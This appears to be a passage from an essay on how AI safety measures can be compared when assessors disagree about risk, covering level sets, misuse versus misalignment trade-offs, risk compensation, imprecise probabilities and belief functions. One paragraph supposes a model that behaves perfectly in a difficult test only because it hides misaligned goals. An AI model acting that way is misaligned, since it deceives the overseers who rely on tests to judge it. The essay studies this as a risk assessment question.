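AI developers have to choose safety measures long before any regulator could settle on a number like the NRC's target for core damage, but they can compare some measures without one. Two people who disagree about how dangerous a deployment is can still agree about which changes would make it safer, or which would have no effect on the danger.

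### Shared contour lines

A level set contains all the combinations of model, plan and safety measures that one assessor rates as equally risky, so holding risk constant means staying within one level set. If two assessors have the same level sets, they agree about which changes hold risk constant, even if they give different figures for the risk. Similarly, two hikers whose maps of the same hill are in metres and feet read different numbers, but they agree about which points are equally high and which way is up because the contour lines run through the same places.

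For example, a developer and a critic might give these yearly chances of catastrophe for the wide plan. (All the estimates of risk in this section are invented unless a source is named.)

| Filter | Developer's estimate | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter, blocks 5% of harmless requests | 0.1% | 10% |
| New filter, blocks 5% | 0.06% | 6% |
| New filter, loosened to block 3% | 0.1% | 10% |

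The critic's figures are a hundred times as high as the developer's. But both think that loosening the new filter brings the risk back exactly to where it was with the old one, so the developer can tell the critic that risk has stayed constant and the critic will agree. In general, this works whenever the critic's risk function is an increasing transform of the developer's:

*R*₂ = *f*(*R*₁),

where *f* gives a higher result whenever *R*₁ is higher. The two assessors then also agree about which of any two options is riskier.

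This weakens the argument that there is no shared risk to hold constant. That argument relies on people disagreeing about how risky each option is, but they only need to agree on which options are equally risky. They probably will if they disagree only about a factor that affects every option equally, such as how often a model will attempt something catastrophic.

Even so, if the limit were 1%, the developer and the critic would disagree about whether to release the model. They would also disagree about how much the new filter is worth. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.06% is worth $400 million, and cutting it from 10% to 6% is worth $40 billion.

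Assessors can also disagree about which measure is safer when one is untested. Suppose two assessors both put the risk at 1 in 10,000 if a new filter works and 10 in 10,000 if it fails, and consider the two outcomes equally likely. Both therefore put the overall risk with the new filter at 5.5 in 10,000. The first assessor puts the risk with the old filter at 5 in 10,000, and the second puts it at 8 in 10,000. They agree that the old filter is worse than a new one that works and better than a new one that fails, but only the second would switch to the new filter.

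### When the ranking reverses

Assessors are much less likely to share level sets when a model is dangerous in more than one way. Suppose Assessor 1 thinks a deployment has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse and a 0.1% chance of causing one through misalignment. Assessor 2 thinks these chances are 0.1% and 10%. One safety measure would halve the chance of a catastrophe from misuse, and another would halve the chance of one from misalignment. If at most one catastrophe can happen, the totals are:

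| Measures adopted | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Misuse measure only | 0.6% | 10.05% |
| Misalignment measure only | 1.05% | 5.1% |
| Both | 0.55% | 5.05% |

If the developer could adopt only one measure, Assessor 1 would choose the misuse measure and Assessor 2 the misalignment measure. The two middle rows are in opposite orders in the two assessors' columns, so no increasing transform can turn one column into the other.

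In this case, a developer who tried to hold risk constant by one assessor's estimates could greatly increase it by the other's. A developer who agrees with Assessor 2 could adopt the misalignment measure and then loosen the misuse filters until the total is back at 10.1%. Assessor 2's estimate for misuse would then have risen from 0.1% to 5.1%, a 51-fold increase. If Assessor 1 also thinks that the looser filters make misuse 51 times as likely, Assessor 1's total rises from 1.1% to about 51%.

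Averaging the two opinions doesn't settle the dispute fairly. The averages are 0.55% for misuse and 5.05% for misalignment, which favours the misalignment measure, but only because Assessor 2's figures are larger. Better evidence would help more. Redwood Research points out, in its account of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, that evidence about the importance of different risks helps a developer to trade them off. For these two measures, the assessors would only need to agree on which risk is more likely to cause a catastrophe, not on the size of either, because both would choose the measure that addresses the likelier cause.

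The assessors already agree about part of the table. They both think that adopting both measures is better than adopting only one, and that adopting either one is better than adopting neither. People with very different expectations about AI have found similar agreement. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor 2025), some of the co-authors expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to be gradual. They all support requiring developers to be transparent and having independent auditors check them. CFG, a European think tank, compared possible futures instead of people's views. It identified twenty policy options that each perform well in all five of its scenarios, which include an arms race between the United States and China and a world of international cooperation.

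A measure that every assessor expects to help is a good place to start, but it may not be the best use of money. Both measures in the table meet this condition, and the assessors still disagree about which to fund first. CFG also assessed how urgent, politically tractable and difficult each option was.

### When developers respond to safer models

The two assessors' agreement depends on the developer changing nothing else. People may take more risks with a system once it is safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though it is hard to measure because drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer.

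A simple model shows how large the effect could be in theory. Outsiders do an amount of safety work *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it is deployed. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe, and the chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*). More capability therefore lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it if capability stays the same. The developer maximizes

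(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*),

where a catastrophe has a value of zero and *k* is how much the developer values a world without AI.

Each extra unit of capability raises the value of survival by a fraction of about 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction of about 1/*S*. The developer adds capability until these fractions are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *k* is 0, meaning the developer thinks a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, it chooses *C* = *S*. The chance of survival is then e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does, because the developer doubles the capability if outsiders double the safety work.

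This developer holds risk exactly constant by its own estimate. Two hypothetical assessors, who are not part of the original model, can help show whether others would agree. The first thinks each unit of safety work protects people only half as well as the developer believes. The second thinks the danger grows with the square of capability.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Developer: e^(−*C*/*S*) | First assessor: e^(−2*C*/*S*) | Second assessor: e^(−*C*²/(5*S*)) |
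|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 37% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 37% | 13.5% | 1.8% |

The first assessor is much more pessimistic than the developer but agrees that the risk is constant, because both estimates depend only on the ratio of capability to safety work. The second assessor starts with the same 13.5% chance of survival as the first but estimates that it falls to 1.8%. If safety work doubled, the second assessor would want capability to rise by no more than about 41%. So assessors who agree on today's figure may disagree about whether a change keeps it constant.

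In the more likely case that the developer prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe, safety work lowers the chance of survival in this model. Suppose *k* is 5. With 5 units of safety work, the developer doesn't deploy anything dangerous and survival is certain. With 10 units, it chooses a capability of 5, and the chance of survival falls to about 61%. With 20 units, it chooses 15, and the chance falls to about 47%. These are good decisions from the developer's point of view, because the AI has become valuable enough to be worth the risk.

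These results depend heavily on the assumption that the developer can always gain from more capability. If capability could not go above 10, survival in the same example would be about 61% with 20 units of safety work and 78% with 40. Flying probably has a similar limit, because passengers would gain little from a more reckless flight. Nobody would board an airliner as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first aircraft, so early safety improvements may well have increased the number of deaths by making flying popular, but later improvements saved lives. Developers who are already releasing everything they can also cannot offset safety work by releasing more. Safety work will have the strongest side effects if developers are holding back a very valuable model because they are afraid of it.

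Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call a related problem the dangerous valley. A safety measure can make a system safe enough that the developer wants to deploy it, but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. Suppose a developer will accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and the public only 1%. A measure that cuts a model's risk from 10% to 3% then raises the risk to the public from zero to 3%, because the developer would not otherwise have deployed the model. Whether the measure is an improvement therefore depends on whether it is compared with deploying the model unprotected or with not deploying it. Guest and colleagues suggest remedies including a licensing system, in which a regulator can block a deployment that is riskier than society will accept.

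### Ranges of probabilities

A decision-maker who doesn't want to choose between Assessor 1 and Assessor 2 could keep both opinions and report that the chance of catastrophe if neither measure is used is between 1.1% and 10.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a fuller version of this idea, in which a set of probability functions represents your beliefs. The set is like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion about everything, and the range only summarizes their opinions.

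One argument for ranges comes from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities makes both choices sensible, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. But both choices make sense for someone who gives red a chance of 1/3, gives blue a chance of anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and dislikes not knowing the odds. Similarly, a regulator might prefer a deployment plan with a well-tested 1% risk to one whose risk could be anything from 0 to 2%.

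Ranges can also be useful when assessors agree. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks, and nobody knows whether they miss the same ones. The proportion that gets past both could be anything from 0 to 10%. Reporting 1% assumes that the filters fail independently. Assessors can still agree that adding the second filter won't let more attacks through.

Keeping the committee's opinions separate also avoids a problem with averaging them. Suppose one assessor gives each of two safeguards a 1/3 chance of failing, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both are sure that the safeguards fail independently. Averaging their opinions gives each safeguard a 1/2 chance of failing, so if the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1/4. But the assessors put that chance at 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. The averaged opinion therefore implies that the failures are correlated,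 which neither assessor believes.

Once a decision-maker has a range, they need a rule for using it. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several. Under interval dominance, one option beats another only if its worst figure is better than the other's best. Under maximality, a decision-maker rejects an option only if every member of the committee prefers the same alternative to it. Other rules compare only the worst figures or only the best ones. Applied to the two safety measures, they give these verdicts:

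| Rule | Both measures or neither? | Misuse measure or misalignment measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | No verdict | No verdict |
| Maximality | Both | No verdict |
| Compare the worst figures | Both | Misalignment measure |
| Compare the best figures | Both | Misuse measure |

Interval dominance can't be used even to rank adopting both measures above adopting neither, although both assessors would adopt both, because the range with both measures (0.55% to 5.05%) overlaps the range with neither (1.1% to 10.1%). This is a serious problem for anyone who publishes only ranges, because readers can't see that every committee member thinks the risk has halved. Publishing each assessor's estimates with and without the measures would be more helpful.

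The worst-case rule always gives an answer, but in effect it lets the most pessimistic assessor decide. Troffaes notes that this rule usually picks a single option even when people know nothing. Interval dominance and maximality instead leave more options when people know less. His example is six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance rules out one bet and maximality rules out two. E-admissibility, a stricter rule that keeps only the bets that are best for at least one possible value of the chance, rules out three. The worst-case rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, though that bet isn't the best for any possible value of the chance.

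A compromise between the assessors can have the same weakness. Suppose that for the price of one full measure, the developer could buy weak versions of both, which cut each danger by 20%. The total would be 0.88% for Assessor 1 and 8.08% for Assessor 2. Maximality allows this, because each assessor prefers it to the other's favourite. But tossing a coin to decide which full measure to buy would give an average risk of about 0.83% for Assessor 1 and 7.6% for Assessor 2, so both assessors should prefer the coin toss. (They would do better still to look for a stronger compromise.)

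Two options aren't necessarily equally risky just because a rule gives no verdict on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good test, which is to improve one option slightly. If the two were equal, any improvement would break the tie. If the misuse measure cut misuse by 55% instead of 50%, Assessor 2 would still strongly prefer the misalignment measure, and the committee would still be divided. So a developer can't say it has held risk constant just because its assessors can't agree on which plan is riskier.

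New evidence often narrows a range of probabilities. If a committee's estimates of the chance that a filter has a hidden flaw run from 1% to 50%, and a test result is ten times as likely without the flaw as with it, the range becomes about 0.1% to 9%. But a range of 0 to 100% stays the same after any such test, because some members are already certain, so someone who uses that range to express total ignorance can never learn from the evidence.

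Evidence can also widen the range of estimates. Two assessors might both give a 50% chance that a model is misaligned, then see it behave perfectly in a difficult test. One thinks an aligned model is four times as likely as a misaligned one to behave this well, and moves to 20%. The other suspects that only a model hiding its goals would be so careful, thinks the result is four times as likely if the model is misaligned, and moves to 80%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They agreed about the risk before the test but disagreed about how to interpret the result, so a developer who had promised to hold risk constant would now have to say whose estimate it was using.

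Decision-makers who consider measures one at a time can also miss a good combination. The philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first pays $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, and the second pays $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. You could reasonably refuse either bet alone, but anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5.

Two assessors may each reject one of two safety measures but accept both together. Letting outside researchers study a model's weights might lower the risk by 15 in 10,000 according to Assessor 2, who worries about misalignment, but raise it by 10 in 10,000 according to Assessor 1, who worries about theft and misuse. Giving an AI monitor wide powers over users' accounts might lower the risk by 15 in 10,000 according to Assessor 1 but raise it by 10 in 10,000 according to Assessor 2. If either assessor can veto a measure, neither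 measure will be adopted. But if the measures' effects add up, adopting both would lower the risk by 5 in 10,000 according to each assessor. Regulators should therefore ask assessors about packages as well as single measures.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn wants experts to separate two kinds of uncertainty that a probability mixes together. Randomness is not knowing which side of a die will come up, and ignorance is not knowing what is on the sides. He imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

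You have seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. In the theory of the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, belief is the strength of the evidence for something, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. Two sides are blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

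Lohn writes such an opinion about a catastrophe as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that it will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is *C* and plausibility is *C* + *I*. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability using *C*/(*C* + *N*). He shows that the sceptics and worriers of the 2023 project, whose median forecasts differed by a factor of 250, could have had the same belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives a probability of 0.001. The worriers' could be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.25. The two groups would then agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe, but disagree about the strength of the case against it and about how much is unknown.

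This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. As Lohn acknowledges, their arguments suggest that they did hold different beliefs, because the worriers gave reasons to expect a catastrophe and the sceptics gave reasons not to.

The conversion rule is the weakest part of the proposal. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a suspect. The triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2], because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence of guilt or innocence. Lohn says the probability of guilt is above 80% but that there is no basis for deciding how far above. But his rule gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0), or 100%. It would also give 100% if the witness were only 1% reliable, and with no evidence either way it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

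In *The intersection probability*, Cuzzolin (2022) reviews Lohn's rule, under the name "relative belief", along with several others. The pignistic rule divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes, which gives *C* + *I*/2 when the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe. The relative plausibility rule divides the plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of the plausibilities of both outcomes, which gives (*C* + *I*)/(1 + *I*).

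| Triplet | Lohn's rule | Pignistic rule | Relative plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 25% | 33% |
| Worriers | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 100% | 60% | 56% |

For the same triplets, the sceptics' and worriers' probabilities differ by a factor of 250 under Lohn's rule but only by a factor of two under the pignistic rule. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance acts like a prior of 50%. But combining a triplet with a 50% prior by Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine independent evidence, gives the result in the last column, not Lohn's.

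Specialists haven't settled on a rule. In *On the plausibility transformation method for translating belief function models* (2006), Cobb and Shenoy argue for relative plausibility because the pignistic rule sometimes gives results that seem inconsistent with Dempster's rule. Cuzzolin proposes a fourth rule for probability intervals, which agrees with the pignistic rule when there are only two outcomes.

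The choice of rule can change which of two deployment plans looks safer. Suppose a new, little-studied plan has the triplet [0.001, 0.099, 0.9], and a well-studied plan has [0.05, 0.85, 0.1]. Lohn's rule gives the new plan a 1% chance of catastrophe and the well-studied plan about 5.6%. The pignistic rule gives them about 45% and 10%. Lohn's rule makes the new plan look safer because it leaves out how little anyone knows about it, which is odd in a proposal meant to draw attention to ignorance.

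Comparing the triplets directly is safer. One plan is better than another if it has both a lower belief and a lower plausibility of catastrophe. Neither plan in this example meets that test, because the new plan has the lower belief (0.1% against 5%) and the well-studied plan has the lower plausibility (15% against 90.1%).

A decision-maker who has to choose a plan can use the Hurwicz criterion, one of several rules that *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews. The criterion gives the worst case a weight of *α* and the best case a weight of 1 − *α*, so a plan's score is *C* + *αI*, and a lower score is better. The well-studied plan has the lower score if *α* is above about 6%, so two people who disagreed widely about how cautious to be, with weights of 20% and 90% for example, would both choose it.

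Combining several experts' triplets is also difficult, because different methods give different results. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. If they are instead 85% and 80% confident that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives about 4%. In the same case, Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between their opinions. He accepts that having so many methods is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at estimating the strength of evidence than at estimating probabilities.

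Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe happening. The answers would be most useful to a regulator deciding who bears the burden of proof. A limit on belief would let a developer release a model until critics found evidence of danger, while a limit on plausibility would make the developer find evidence of safety first. If the limit were 10%, the triplets Lohn suggests for the sceptics and the worriers would lead both groups to approve a release under the belief limit and refuse it under the plausibility limit.
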